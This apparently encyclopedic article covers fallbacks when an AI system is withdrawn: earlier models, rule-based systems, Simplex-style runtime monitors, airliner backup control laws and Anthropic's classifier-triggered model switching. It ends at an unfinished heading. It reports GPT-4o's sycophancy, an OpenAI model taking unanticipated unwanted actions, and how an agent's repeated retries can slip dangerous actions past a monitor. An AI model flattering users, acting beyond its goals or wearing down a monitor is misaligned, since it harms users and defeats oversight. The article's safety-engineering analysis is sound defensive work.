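# Falling back to older, simpler or narrower automation instead of to human staff

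## What an organization can fall back to when its AI system is withdrawn

Many organizations use an AI system to answer customers, write software or process claims, and sometimes they have to switch it off. That system is the *main system*, and whatever takes over from it, whether a machine or people, is the *fallback*. The traditional fallback is *manual operation*, in which people do the work without the usual automation. An organization that has rebuilt itself around AI may have too few people left for that, or its people may be too slow. It can then turn to automation that is older, simpler or narrower than the main system, such as last year's model or a program that follows fixed rules.

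Microsoft's HAX Toolkit, a collection of design guidance for products that contain AI, includes a pattern for systems that are too uncertain to act. The designers work out beforehand the level of uncertainty at which failure becomes more likely or more serious for the user. When the system reaches that level, control passes to a human or to another automated solution, which may be a previous technology or a simpler version of the same model. Microsoft recommends the pattern for safety-critical applications and for services whose contracts promise a certain uptime, among others, provided that the user's goal can be reached another way. Its reference list begins with an old example of the idea, Katz's back-off model, a statistical method that predicts the next word from the last few words or, when it has too few examples of that sequence, from a shorter one.

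Microsoft wrote the pattern for a single interaction that stalls, which is a smaller problem than withdrawing a whole system. A confidence threshold is one form of *monitor*, the component that determines when control passes from the main system to the fallback. It works when the problem is the system's own uncertainty, but a defective model can assign complete confidence to a wrong answer, and a confidence score doesn't reflect a government order to withdraw the system. The first pitfall on Microsoft's list is a related failure, a fallback that comes too late or cannot fix the original problem.

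### Why a main system goes out of service

Outages are the most ordinary reason an organization loses its AI system. On the morning of 3 September 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok failed at overlapping times. In *Widespread AI outage underway*, Walker (2026) noted that such failures are common but that it is unusual for all three services to fail at once. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue, and SpaceXAI confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. The companies published nothing in the following day that confirmed a common cause.

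A model can also keep running but do the work badly. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company's standard evaluations and its trial with a small group of users had both looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, so the defect became clear only after release, through a weekend of user feedback and internal signals.

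Governments can order a system out of use. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told most US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave the Pentagon six months to remove the technology already in military platforms, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a comparable power over makers of general-purpose models. It may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *Article 93*). An order to a maker also affects its customers. In June 2026, a US export-control directive led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 for all its customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

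Finally, developers may see signs that a system pursues aims nobody set. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company paused internal access to a model after it took unwanted actions that the company had not anticipated in testing. OpenAI later restored limited access and concluded that developers need the ability to pause or roll back. In August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities advanced faster than safety and alignment. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took this as a sign that OpenAI's forthcoming model was misaligned, meaning that it went against its intended goals. That was a journalist's inference; OpenAI took its new precautions because of a finding about the model's potential for cyberattacks.

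### Why people may be unable to take over

The staff an organization would fall back to may have left. During a run of US outages in November 2026, a manager with experience running large online services wrote in *Is Everything Broken?*, a post on Rands in Repose, that companies hoping for productivity gains from AI had laid off staff who knew how things worked and had never written it down. The manager was certain of this but gave no figures.

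Staff who remain may no longer understand the work well enough to do it. Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt* describes companies where AI writes code faster than people can review it, so that when something new goes wrong, no single engineer fully understands the system. (Microsoft had not attributed its own outage that month to AI-written code.) Some work has also become too fast for even the most skilled people. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, can act across many systems at once, and ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* notes that recovering from an incident may then involve undoing many of their actions as well as restoring a service.

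These points don't apply to every organization. Johnny Yu, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told ITPro that AI still usually speeds work up and is seldom a core part of how an application functions. A firm that uses AI this way can carry on by hand when its AI goes down, but more slowly.

### The available fallbacks

An *earlier model* is a previous version or generation of an AI model that is less capable than the current one and has been in use longer. Returning to one is a form of *rollback*, replacing the current version of software or a model with an earlier one. OpenAI rolled back a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Late on the Sunday after its release, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company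 wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

An organization can also move to a different model, often a smaller one. After the February order, the US State Department switched its internal chatbot, StateChat, from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. According to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026), the change set the chatbot's data back from June 2025 to May 2024. Employees who had built custom assistants on Claude had until 6 March, a week after the order, to move them. The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* called the replacement outdated. It is hard to say whether it was also smaller, because neither company publishes the size of these models. Small models are appealing because an organization can run them on its own computers, and Microsoft lists offline use among the possible benefits of a fallback.

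A *rule-based system* is software that follows explicit conditions written by people and learns nothing from data. The computer manufacturer DEC used one called XCON from around 1980 to turn a customer's requirements into a full specification for a working machine. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. XCON was DEC's main system, but a manufacturer today could keep a similar program as a backup for an AI model.

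A *narrow tool* is software that does one bounded task when a person or another program runs it. In an insurance office that has lost its AI, a clerk might use one tool to read the text off a scanned form and another to look up a policy. The clerk chooses which tool to use and what to do with the result, so the office still needs clerks, though perhaps fewer than it would need with only paper and a telephone.

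An organization can also fall back to people alone. In Microsoft's pattern, a chatbot that cannot continue may hand the conversation to a member of the user support staff, who answers the customer directly. Microsoft warns that such handovers go wrong when the signal is unclear or late, or when the person receiving control does not know how to take over or what to do next.

The remaining option is to stop the work. In November 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control, halted all flights in the country for several hours. *Why is Everything Breaking?* (Hanna and Muldowney) reports that officials eventually blamed newly installed fibre-optic cable, so this was not an AI failure, but it shows a full-scale stop. The agency chose to halt flights, whereas the cash machines and email accounts that failed in the same wave of outages, described in *Old infrastructure,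 AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (Kitson, 2026), stopped without anyone deciding that they should. Stopping suits work that can safely wait, as flights can while planes are on the ground, but a hospital ward cannot pause its patients' care.

### One claim, several layers

Organizations can combine these options in a *layered fallback*, a fixed order in which each option takes over when the one before it fails or cannot handle a case. ITPro advises designing such arrangements in advance, whether they involve another model, reduced functions or a manual process, and then testing them like any other emergency plan.

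Suppose that an insurer, invented for this purpose, had such an arrangement on the real morning of 3 September 2026. At about eight o'clock Pacific time a customer is partway through a claim for a burst pipe. The main system is Claude Opus 5, which the insurer reaches through Anthropic's API, the interface by which one program calls another. The request fails. The monitor in this case is a simple counter, and after three failed requests it sends the claim to Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model. That fails too, because the outage affected Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 alike, as IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* recorded. The third layer is Grok, a different company's model, and Grok's API is also down. (This part is barely hypothetical. Cursor, a coding tool that draws on models from several providers, had problems that morning and blamed both Claude and Grok.)

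The fourth layer is a rule-based program on the insurer's own computers. It approves a claim if the policy is current, the sum is small and the customer has made no other claim that year. The computers are working, but the burst pipe has ruined a kitchen and the sum is too large, so the program passes the claim to a claims adjuster, who uses a narrow tool to find the policy. She has to ask the customer several questions again because the half-finished conversation stayed with Claude. Yu told ITPro that, as far as he knows, the state of a conversation cannot simply move to another model. If every adjuster already has a full queue, the last layer is to stop and leave the claim waiting.

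This customer's wait might have been short. Anthropic said the effects of its outage had ended by 9:16, little more than an hour after the first failed request. If the insurer had withdrawn Claude because of a defect or a legal order, the claim could have waited for weeks, and the lower layers would have had to handle all of the insurer's business.

### Older, simpler and narrower

Age, simplicity and narrowness are separate properties of an automated system, and older systems are often not simpler. An older system has been in use longer, so people have had more time to discover its faults. A simpler system is one where a person can more easily work out what it will do and why. A narrower system can perform fewer kinds of tasks, which limits the kinds of damage it can do.

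The GPT-4o version that OpenAI returned to was older than the one it replaced, but neither simpler nor narrower. OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models by starting with a large base model, training it further on examples of ideal responses, and then adjusting it by reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored responses more likely. The scores come from several sources, and the company calls choosing the right set a difficult question. The earlier model was not easy to inspect, and it could still discuss almost any subject a user raised.

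A policy-lookup script that a programmer wrote last week may be simple and narrow without being old. XCON was narrow and by 1987 fairly old, but it was not simple. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reported that over seven years it had grown to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. It still performed satisfactorily, but DEC found it increasingly hard to change and was writing a successor in a new programming language. This suggests that a rule base kept for emergencies would be hard to rely on without regular maintenance, since up to half of XCON's rules might have been out of date after a year without it.

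So the argument for one property does not apply to the others. Long experience with a model is a reason to expect fewer surprises from it, but it does not let anyone check the model's reasoning.

### What divides the main views

People disagree about which fallback is best. Some prefer a simple program whose behaviour engineers have verified in advance. Others prefer an earlier AI model, arguing that a simple program can do too little of the work, while last year's model can do most of it and has a known record. A third group wants people to be the last fallback in every case, on the grounds that only people can deal with a situation nobody foresaw. A fourth distrusts all standby systems, since a system that sits idle may fail when an organization needs it.

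Much of the disagreement is about whether the main system and the fallback have a *shared fault*, a defect in both that would remain after the switch. For example, Todd Thiemann, an analyst at Omdia, told ITPro that after an attacker has corrupted an AI system's data, restoring the most recent backup may bring the corruption back. A second question is the *capability loss*, meaning how much work, quality or speed the organization loses by running on the fallback. A third is whether the switch restores *human direction*, meaning that people decide what the organization does and can check and change it.

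## The case for a simple, verified fallback

Safety engineers have worked on a version of this problem since the 1970s. They want the performance of programs too complicated to prove correct, even where a failure could kill people. Their usual answer is to run the complicated program and keep a much simpler one ready to take over. They *verify* the simple program, meaning they show by proof or exhaustive checking that it meets its specification. An organization that followed this approach would run the most capable AI it could get and keep a rule-based system small enough to check in full as a fallback.

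In *System structure for software fault tolerance*, Randell (1975) proposed an early form of the idea, called the *recovery block*. A programmer writes two or more versions of a routine and a test that any acceptable result must pass. The computer saves its current state, runs the first version and applies the test. If the result fails, the computer restores the saved state and runs the next version. If every version fails, it reports an error. Engineers already kept spare hardware for parts that broke, but Randell's scheme was meant to handle design mistakes, which a spare copy of the same software would also contain.

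A recovery block needs a test that recognizes a bad result and a way back to the earlier state. An insurance office may have both, since it can compare a proposed payout with the policy's maximum before paying it. An aircraft in flight often has neither, because there may be no way to tell whether one small rudder movement is correct, and the aircraft cannot return to where it was a second ago.

### The Simplex architecture

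In the 1990s Lui Sha, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues developed the *Simplex architecture* for equipment of this kind. Its first purpose was to make upgrades safe. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had found a way to improve yield and quality. The line manager refused to install it because the technician who wrote the control programs had left and the last attempt to change them had halted production.

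The standard protection was to run copies of the software on several computers and use the output that most of them produced. Sha and his colleagues pointed out that this makes upgrading nearly impossible. An upgrade to a minority of the copies has no effect because the others outvote them, and once engineers upgrade the majority, a single bug in the new version brings down the system. Simplex instead pairs programs that may give different outputs, as long as each meets the same safety requirements. The report's analogy is infant formula, which differs from mother's milk but meets a baby's basic needs.

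The architecture has three parts. The main system is a high-performance controller, which may use methods that are very hard to verify, such as neural networks. The fallback is a simple controller that uses well-understood methods and trades performance for stability. The monitor switches between them according to the state of the equipment. Engineers have to verify the monitor as well as the fallback. They also have to isolate both from the main system, which could otherwise disable the fallback by overwriting its memory or using up its computing time.

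In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a program that sorts lists. The list must come out in the right order, while speed is merely desirable. The programmer has a verified version of bubble sort, a slow method that repeatedly swaps neighbouring items, and a fast program that is too complicated to verify. The fast program runs inside an enclosure where it can rearrange the items but cannot add, remove or alter them. A checker then reads through the result once to see whether it is in order, which is much quicker than sorting. If the order is wrong, or the fast program overruns its time limit, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The fast program can therefore delay the output but cannot make it incorrect. Sha notes that the output would still be correct if a human did the sorting in place of the fast program.

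The checker can recognize a correctly sorted list, so this example works like a recovery block. For an aircraft or a chemical plant, the monitor instead predicts the state a command would leave the equipment in. It lets the command through if the fallback could still recover from that state, without having to determine whether the command was the best one.

The switch therefore has to come well before the limit of safe operation. In slides on Sha's 2001 paper, both titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo compares the problem to a car approaching a wall, where braking at the last moment is too late. Engineers first write down the limits, such as a maximum engine speed. Inside those limits they look for a smaller *recovery region*, the set of states from which the fallback can bring the equipment back to its target without exceeding any limit. If the equipment's behaviour is close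 to linear, they can calculate this region as the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the limits. The mathematics guarantees that a state inside the ellipsoid stays there while the fallback is in control, so the monitor hands over at the ellipsoid's edge. Where no precise model exists, as with some chemical processes, engineers may have to map the region by experiment.

Sha's group at the University of Illinois built a public demonstration with an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps moving its base. Visitors could submit control software over the web, including software with deliberate bugs. When the submitted software started to lose control, the system took over again and kept the pendulum upright.

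### What simplicity adds to reliability

Sha's 2001 paper supports the design with a small mathematical model. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides that draws on Sha's own, lists the three assumptions behind it. Complexity breeds bugs, the last few bugs are much harder to find than the first, and every budget is finite. The model treats failures as random events that arrive at a constant rate. That rate rises with the system's complexity, C, and falls with the effort, E, that developers put into it. If the constant of proportionality is 1, the probability that a system runs for a time t without failing is

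R = exp(−Ct/E)

In an illustrative case with t = 1 and a total effort of 10, the full system has a complexity of 10 and the simple one a complexity of 1. If developers spend all their effort on the full system, its reliability is exp(−1), or 0.37. If they split it evenly, each system gets an effort of 5. The full system's reliability is then exp(−2), or 0.14, and the simple system's is exp(−0.2), or 0.82. With a monitor that catches every failure, the pair fails only when both systems fail, which has a probability of 0.86 × 0.18. The pair's reliability is therefore about 0.84.

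If the monitor catches only half of the full system's failures, the pair's chance of working is much lower, at 0.49. The full system works with probability 0.14, and the remaining 0.35 comes from cases where it fails, the monitor catches the failure and the simple system works (0.86 × 0.5 × 0.82).

| Use of a total effort of 10 | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Full system alone | 0.37 |
| Two full systems, 5 each, perfect monitor | 0.25 |
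| Full and simple systems, 5 each, perfect monitor | 0.84 |
| Full and simple systems, 5 each, monitor catches half the failures | 0.49 |
| Simple system alone | 0.90 |

The improvement comes from the fallback's simplicity. A second full system makes matters worse, because each of the two gets too little effort. The monitor matters almost as much as simplicity, because at these numbers it has to catch about a third of the full system's failures before the pair does better than the full system alone.

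In the last row, the simple system does best by itself, which makes Sha's model hard to use as an argument for AI with a backup. The formula counts only failures to meet the critical requirements and leaves out speed and quality, which are the reason for having the full system. An organization that has already decided it needs AI can use the formula for guidance, but the formula gives no reason to adopt AI. It also assumes that both systems draw on one budget. A firm that rents an AI model from Anthropic or OpenAI has an easier trade-off than Sha's, because spending money on a fallback doesn't make the rented model worse.

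Multiplying 0.86 by 0.18 assumes that the two systems fail independently, which experiments with separately written programs have called into question. The assumption makes little difference in this example, because even if the full system failed every time the simple one did, a perfect monitor would still leave the pair at 0.82. Assuming a perfect monitor is less realistic, and according to Foo, Sha himself conceded that neither assumption is easy to meet in practice.

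### Backup control laws in airliners

Sha's main example from practice is the Boeing 777. Its flight computers use *control laws*, formulas that convert the pilot's control inputs into movements of the rudder and other surfaces. According to Sha, Boeing developed a sophisticated set for normal use and based the secondary set on the laws of the older 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. While the normal laws are in use, the aircraft should stay within the range that the secondary laws can handle. Sha calls the 747 laws simple partly because they are mature, reasoning that engineers have little new to check in a component they already trust. The example therefore supports using an old fallback as well as a simple one.

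The handover is less like Simplex than Sha's account suggests. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), a handbook chapter by a Boeing engineer, explains that the computers enter secondary mode when failures elsewhere cause normal mode to lose something it needs, such as all of its airspeed data. The pilots then lose some functions, including the one that discourages them from stalling the aircraft. The aircraft can fly for a long time in secondary mode but may not begin a flight in it. Both modes run on the same three flight computers, and if all three fail, simpler electronics pass the pilots' movements directly to the control surfaces. Pilots can also choose this direct mode with a switch.

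So the 777 changes modes mainly because it has lost data or equipment. A Simplex monitor has a harder task, because it must detect that a complex program is leading the system toward an unsafe state even when all the program's inputs are intact. The 777 supports keeping trusted control laws in reserve, but it is weaker evidence that such a monitor works. A change of mode is also not always smooth. In a test flight that Boeing (2006) analysed, the switch to secondary mode moved the rudder a further four degrees while the pilot was holding the left pedal fully down.

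Airbus relies more on separate machines. The A330 and A340 have three primary computers and two secondary ones, and any one of the five can fly the aircraft (Sommerville, 2004, *Airbus flight control system*). The two kinds come from different companies, use different processors and run software written by different teams. The secondary software is simpler and provides only the critical functions, according to *The Airbus Flight Control System Architecture*. Airbus also uses layers of control laws as fallbacks. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* lists these as normal, alternate and direct, with a mechanical backup below them.

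The Airbus system has so many layers, according to Sommerville, because an aircraft in the air has no state in which it can safely stop. He knew of no accident caused by a failure of the system's hardware or software, though several may have involved the way pilots understood it. He traced one accident, a runway overrun at Warsaw, to a mistake in the specification, which the system had followed correctly. Verification can't catch such a mistake because it only checks a program against its specification.

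### Controllers that learn

*Runtime assurance* means checking a system while it operates, in addition to testing it beforehand. It has become attractive for controllers that learn from data, which are hard to verify in advance because testing and proof cannot guarantee that they will meet only the situations their designers expected. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses Simplex as its basis for this reason.

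The original Simplex still requires someone to prove the fallback safe, which is difficult when the equipment behaves in a strongly non-linear way. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement. The monitor always keeps a plan that it has already checked, such as flying in circles forever. At each step the main system proposes a command, and the fallback builds a longer plan that begins with this command and ends somewhere safe. The monitor then simulates the whole plan. If the plan stays safe indefinitely, the monitor stores it in place of the old one and lets the command through. If the plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the equipment follows the stored plan.

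The proof of safety is short. The first stored plan is safe, and the monitor replaces each plan only with another safe one, so the equipment always has a safe plan to follow. This holds even if both the main system and the fallback give bad commands.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s flying toward one another. The fallback used neural networks from a collision-avoidance system whose designers had mostly analysed encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet. Under the new monitor, which enforced a minimum of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone led to a collision, while the monitored group kept 1,500.5 feet apart. The monitor also interfered less than the networks did. In a test with four aircraft, which both arrangements handled safely, it let the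 aircraft fly much closer to the routes they were trying to follow. (These tests concerned mid-air collisions; the system that stops real F-16s from flying into the ground is a separate one.)

This result weakens the case for simplicity a little. If a monitor can check every plan, the fallback does not have to be simple, and an earlier AI model might be good enough. But the proof relies entirely on the monitor, which needs an accurate model of what each command will do. Engineers can use physics to build such a model for an F-16, but no comparable model predicts how a customer will respond to a letter.

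### Language-model agents

In 2026 several research groups tried to apply the design to agents that run on language models. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, asked when a monitor's guarantee holds for any main system, including a language model. They found a flaw in a common arrangement in which the monitor tests each proposed action separately and the agent tries again after a rejection. Repeated attempts can get a dangerous action through even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. If the monitor wrongly admits 5 per cent of dangerous actions, its errors are independent and every proposal is dangerous, the chance that at least one gets through is 40 per cent after ten attempts and 92 per cent after fifty.

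The proposed remedy is for the monitor to work out the full set of acceptable actions for the current situation, without relying on what the agent proposes. Any proposal outside the set triggers the fallback. The remaining risk is that the set contains a dangerous action, and further attempts by the agent don't increase that risk. The agent must also have no way to act except through the monitor. If these conditions hold and engineers have certified the fallback, an organization can replace the agent without repeating the safety argument. That would be valuable to a firm whose supplier releases a new model every few months.

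Other projects have built parts of such a system. In *GURU* (2026), a design for engineering and operations work, learned agents do most of the work, and a rules engine sits between them and validated programs, such as a solver or an algorithm that keeps aircraft apart. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) puts a gate on changes that agents propose to a company's cloud computing. The gate strictly enforces the approval procedure, but the judgement of whether a change would do what it should remains probabilistic. *ADMITBench* (2026), a test of advice that language models give to industrial plants, also separates the model that proposes an action from the evaluator that rules on it, but it claims none of the formal guarantees of Simplex.

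Some researchers doubt that the guarantees will carry over to AI agents. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open question whether the older methods can be adapted, because they dealt with broken hardware and explicit logic errors, while agents fail by reasoning badly and ignoring instructions. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that nobody can list all the ways an agent might fail. It cites a safety benchmark on which none of sixteen popular agents scored above 60 per cent, and concludes that a single layer of enforcement is not enough.

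The result from Wan and colleagues partly answers this. Their monitor restricts actions instead of predicting mistakes, so it doesn't need a list of failures. But it does need a definition of the acceptable actions in each situation, and in much office work nobody has written one.

### Which organizational tasks have a safe region

The main objection to this approach is that a bank or a ministry may not have a safe region that engineers can write down, as they can for flight in feet, degrees and knots. Even in engineering, developers had struggled to use Simplex because it was unclear which problems it solves, Crenshaw (2008) reported in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation that Sha supervised. Crenshaw proposed looking for systems whose features divide into a required minimum and desirable extras. Her laboratory ran model cars that had been hitting one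 another. The required minimum there was to avoid collisions, and a car stopped whenever its position was uncertain.

Reordering stock can be divided in this way. Imagine a hospital pharmacy that never uses more than 70 boxes of a drug in a day and has a supplier that always delivers within four days. The critical requirement is that the shelf is never empty. An AI system decides when to order, aiming to keep costs and waste low, and a monitor checks the stock once a day. The fallback is a single rule that places a standard order. The monitor must hand over to it at 350 boxes if no order is on its way. That covers four days of delivery at 70 boxes a day, plus one more day in case the stock falls below 350 just after a check. The 350 boxes mark the edge of the recovery region. If the monitor waited until the shelf looked empty, the new order could arrive too late. The guarantee depends on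 the limits on daily use and delivery time, and an epidemic could cause both to be exceeded.

Payments have a safe region too, if the organization defines it as a limit on losses. The monitor has to keep a running total and refuse any payment that would take the day's spending over the limit, because a cap on each payment alone would let an agent make a hundred payments just below it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes a similar approach to vehicles, extending the checks from avoiding collisions to whether a vehicle can still finish its mission within its remaining budget.

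A spending limit caps the damage but doesn't ensure that the money goes to the right people. Wan and colleagues proved that no monitor that sees only part of the situation can fully solve this problem. If a forged invoice looks exactly like a genuine one, a monitor that lets the forgery through at most 5 per cent of the time can approve the genuine invoice at most 5 per cent of the time. More computing power would not help, because the invoice doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two apart.

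An organization can respond by adding steps between a mistake and the damage it would cause. For systems without continuous measurements, Sha and colleagues defined the safety margin as the smallest number of hazardous states between normal operation and damage. Their example of such a state is a child-proof medicine cap that someone has pushed down but not yet turned. A finance office could hold every large payment for a day and call the supplier before releasing it. A mistaken approval would then have to pass two more stages before the money was gone, and the call might provide information missing from the invoice.

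Some simple fallbacks are safe only for a while. A ministry that pays benefits can't just stop paying them, but if it withdrew its AI, it could repeat last month's payments. Existing claimants would keep their income, but new claimants would get nothing, and payments to people whose circumstances had changed would become increasingly inaccurate. This might work for a few weeks, which is long enough for an outage but not for a long legal ban.

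For other tasks, nobody has agreed on what a safe state is, so no monitor can check for it and no simple rule can restore it. When an official decides an asylum appeal, a wrong refusal can look the same on file as a right one. When a ministry drafts a policy or a bank chooses which industries to lend to, any harm may appear years later, and people may disagree about whether it was harm. A rule-based system could still check that an asylum appeal arrived on time and that the file is complete, but it could not weigh the applicant's evidence.

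## The case for returning to an earlier model

An earlier language model takes the same ordinary-language requests as its successor and returns the same kinds of answer, so most of the organization's work can continue. Last year's model can at least attempt to weigh the evidence in an asylum appeal, for example, which a rule-based system can't do. The organization has also run on the earlier model for months, knows its usual mistakes and has built checks for them.

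Supporters of returning to an earlier model argue that the organization has already accepted its risks. This is a more modest claim than Sha's, since nobody has verified such a model the way Sha's engineers verified a backup controller. A bank that was content to use a model in March has little reason to refuse it in June unless something has changed, such as criminals learning how to fool it. AI developers have mostly expressed this view through their actions when one of their own models causes trouble.

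### Agreeing on the fallback in advance

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes what a developer could do after discovering that a model it has released is dangerous. The mildest responses are to restrict particular users or limit how often anyone can use the model. Others are to remove features or forbid certain uses, and the most drastic is to shut the model down. All of these require the developer to still control access, so they don't work for models that anyone can download.

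In one example, a developer has clear evidence that someone used its model to design a dangerous new pathogen. After an emergency meeting, it moves almost all customers back to the previous generation of model until engineers fix the problem. Only a list of safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, keep the current model, because the threat comes from unknown users and an interruption could badly harm these known ones.

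O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers and safety-critical customers agree on a fallback, such as a previous model, software without AI, or human operators, and write it into their contract. The contract should also give the developer the right to withdraw a model. Any promise of uptime needs an exception for emergencies, or the developer might feel pressure to bring a dangerous model back too soon.

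Keeping an earlier model ready, even a mediocre one, may make a developer more likely to withdraw a newer model in time. A developer that withdraws a model may break its customers' software, lose those customers to less cautious competitors and face legal claims. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for science, after three days, before many other products depended on them. A model that thousands of businesses had built on would be much harder to withdraw. If those businesses could carry on with the previous version, the withdrawal would do less harm to them and to the developer.

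O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the plan. Some customers' software won't run on the substitute, for example because it sends more text than the older model can accept at once. Other customers may sign a contract that requires a backup and never build an adequate one. For a few decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, limiting AI's role from the start may be safer than relying on any fallback.

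The earlier model may also have to be withdrawn. O'Brien and colleagues' definition of full removal from the market includes pulling one or more previous versions if it is unclear whether going back to them would solve the problem.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which governed how the company handled dangerous capabilities, included plans for switching to less capable models. If a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could put in place immediately, the temporary measures included moving users to a less capable model for a particular subject. If temporary measures were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the capability level that required the stronger safeguards.

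### What OpenAI's rollback fixed

OpenAI's rollback of a sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows that a developer can remove a fault before it understands the cause. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including new uses of feedback and memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment, published after the rollback, was that the combination had weakened the main training signal limiting sycophancy. One possible cause was a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not have to settle this before acting, because returning to the previous version removed every change at once, including any improvements.

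The episode also supports giving weight to a model's record of use. OpenAI's tests missed the fault, which became obvious only in public use, and the previous version had already been through that. OpenAI concluded that its evaluations would never catch everything and that real-world use helps it find subtler problems.

A model's record covers only the faults that someone has noticed, though. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the restored version as more balanced than the one removed, which is a weaker claim than saying the problem was gone. The restored version probably still flattered users to some degree, as it had before the update.

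### How Claude Fable 5 hands over single requests

Anthropic made switching to an earlier model part of the everyday operation of Claude Fable 5. It released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted and went only to a small group of approved users. Anthropic considered the model's skills in cybersecurity and biology too dangerous to offer to everyone, so a less capable model answers when Fable 5 users ask about those subjects.

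The monitor is a set of *classifiers*, separate AI systems that look for possible misuse. In a Simplex design, engineers verify the monitor, but nobody can prove that a classifier will recognize every dangerous request. Anthropic instead relied on people trying to get past the classifiers.

Suppose that in October 2026 a researcher asks Fable 5 to summarize a folder of papers, one of which describes how to modify a toxin. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains what would happen in the company's own apps:

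1. The classifiers check the request and everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. The paper on toxins can therefore trigger them even though the question is harmless.
2. The app blocks Fable 5's response and runs the same request on Opus 5, in the same conversation.
3. The researcher sees a notice that the model has changed, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it.
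4. The conversation stays on Opus 5 until she changes it back. If she does, the paper is still part of the conversation and may trigger the classifiers again.
5. If Opus 5's own safeguards also block the request, she has to edit it and try again.

She can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and she decides whether to reword it or send it to a less capable model.

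The fallback depends on the subject and on the model she started with. *Distillation*, in the last row, means extracting a model's reasoning to train a competing model. The table combines Anthropic's page on Fable 5 with its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Flagged subject | From Fable 5 or 5.1 | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
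| High-risk biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No switch |
| Building the most capable language models | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No switch |
| Distillation | An Opus model | Blocked | Blocked |

At launch, Fable 5's flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and distillation all went to Opus 4.8, which was then Anthropic's next most capable model. The flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5, which is newer than Fable 5. Anthropic considers Opus 5 suitable because it is less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks that could lead to dangerous discoveries. Because Opus 5 is the newer model, the argument from a long record doesn't apply to it.

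Businesses that use Claude through the API are not switched to another model automatically. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that a flagged request returns a refusal unless it includes a fallback instruction. Every request needs this instruction, and a "try again" button that builds its own request can easily leave it out. The user then gets a refusal where the rest of the product would have switched models. Anthropic's programming tools also let customers list several models to try in order.

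If a customer runs several AI agents on one job and the classifiers flag a request from one of them, only that agent moves to the fallback. The others stay on Fable 5, so two models of different ability may work on the same job. If the fallback is overloaded, the customer still gets a refusal.

If the switch happens in the middle of an answer, Opus 4.8 can continue from the text Fable 5 has already written, but it can't use Fable 5's internal reasoning or a half-finished instruction to another program. Opus 4.8 also has to read the whole conversation again. Anthropic normally charges 1.25 to 2 times the basic input price to store that text for reuse, but at launch it charged a tenth of the basic price when a classifier forced the switch.

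### How often the fallback answers

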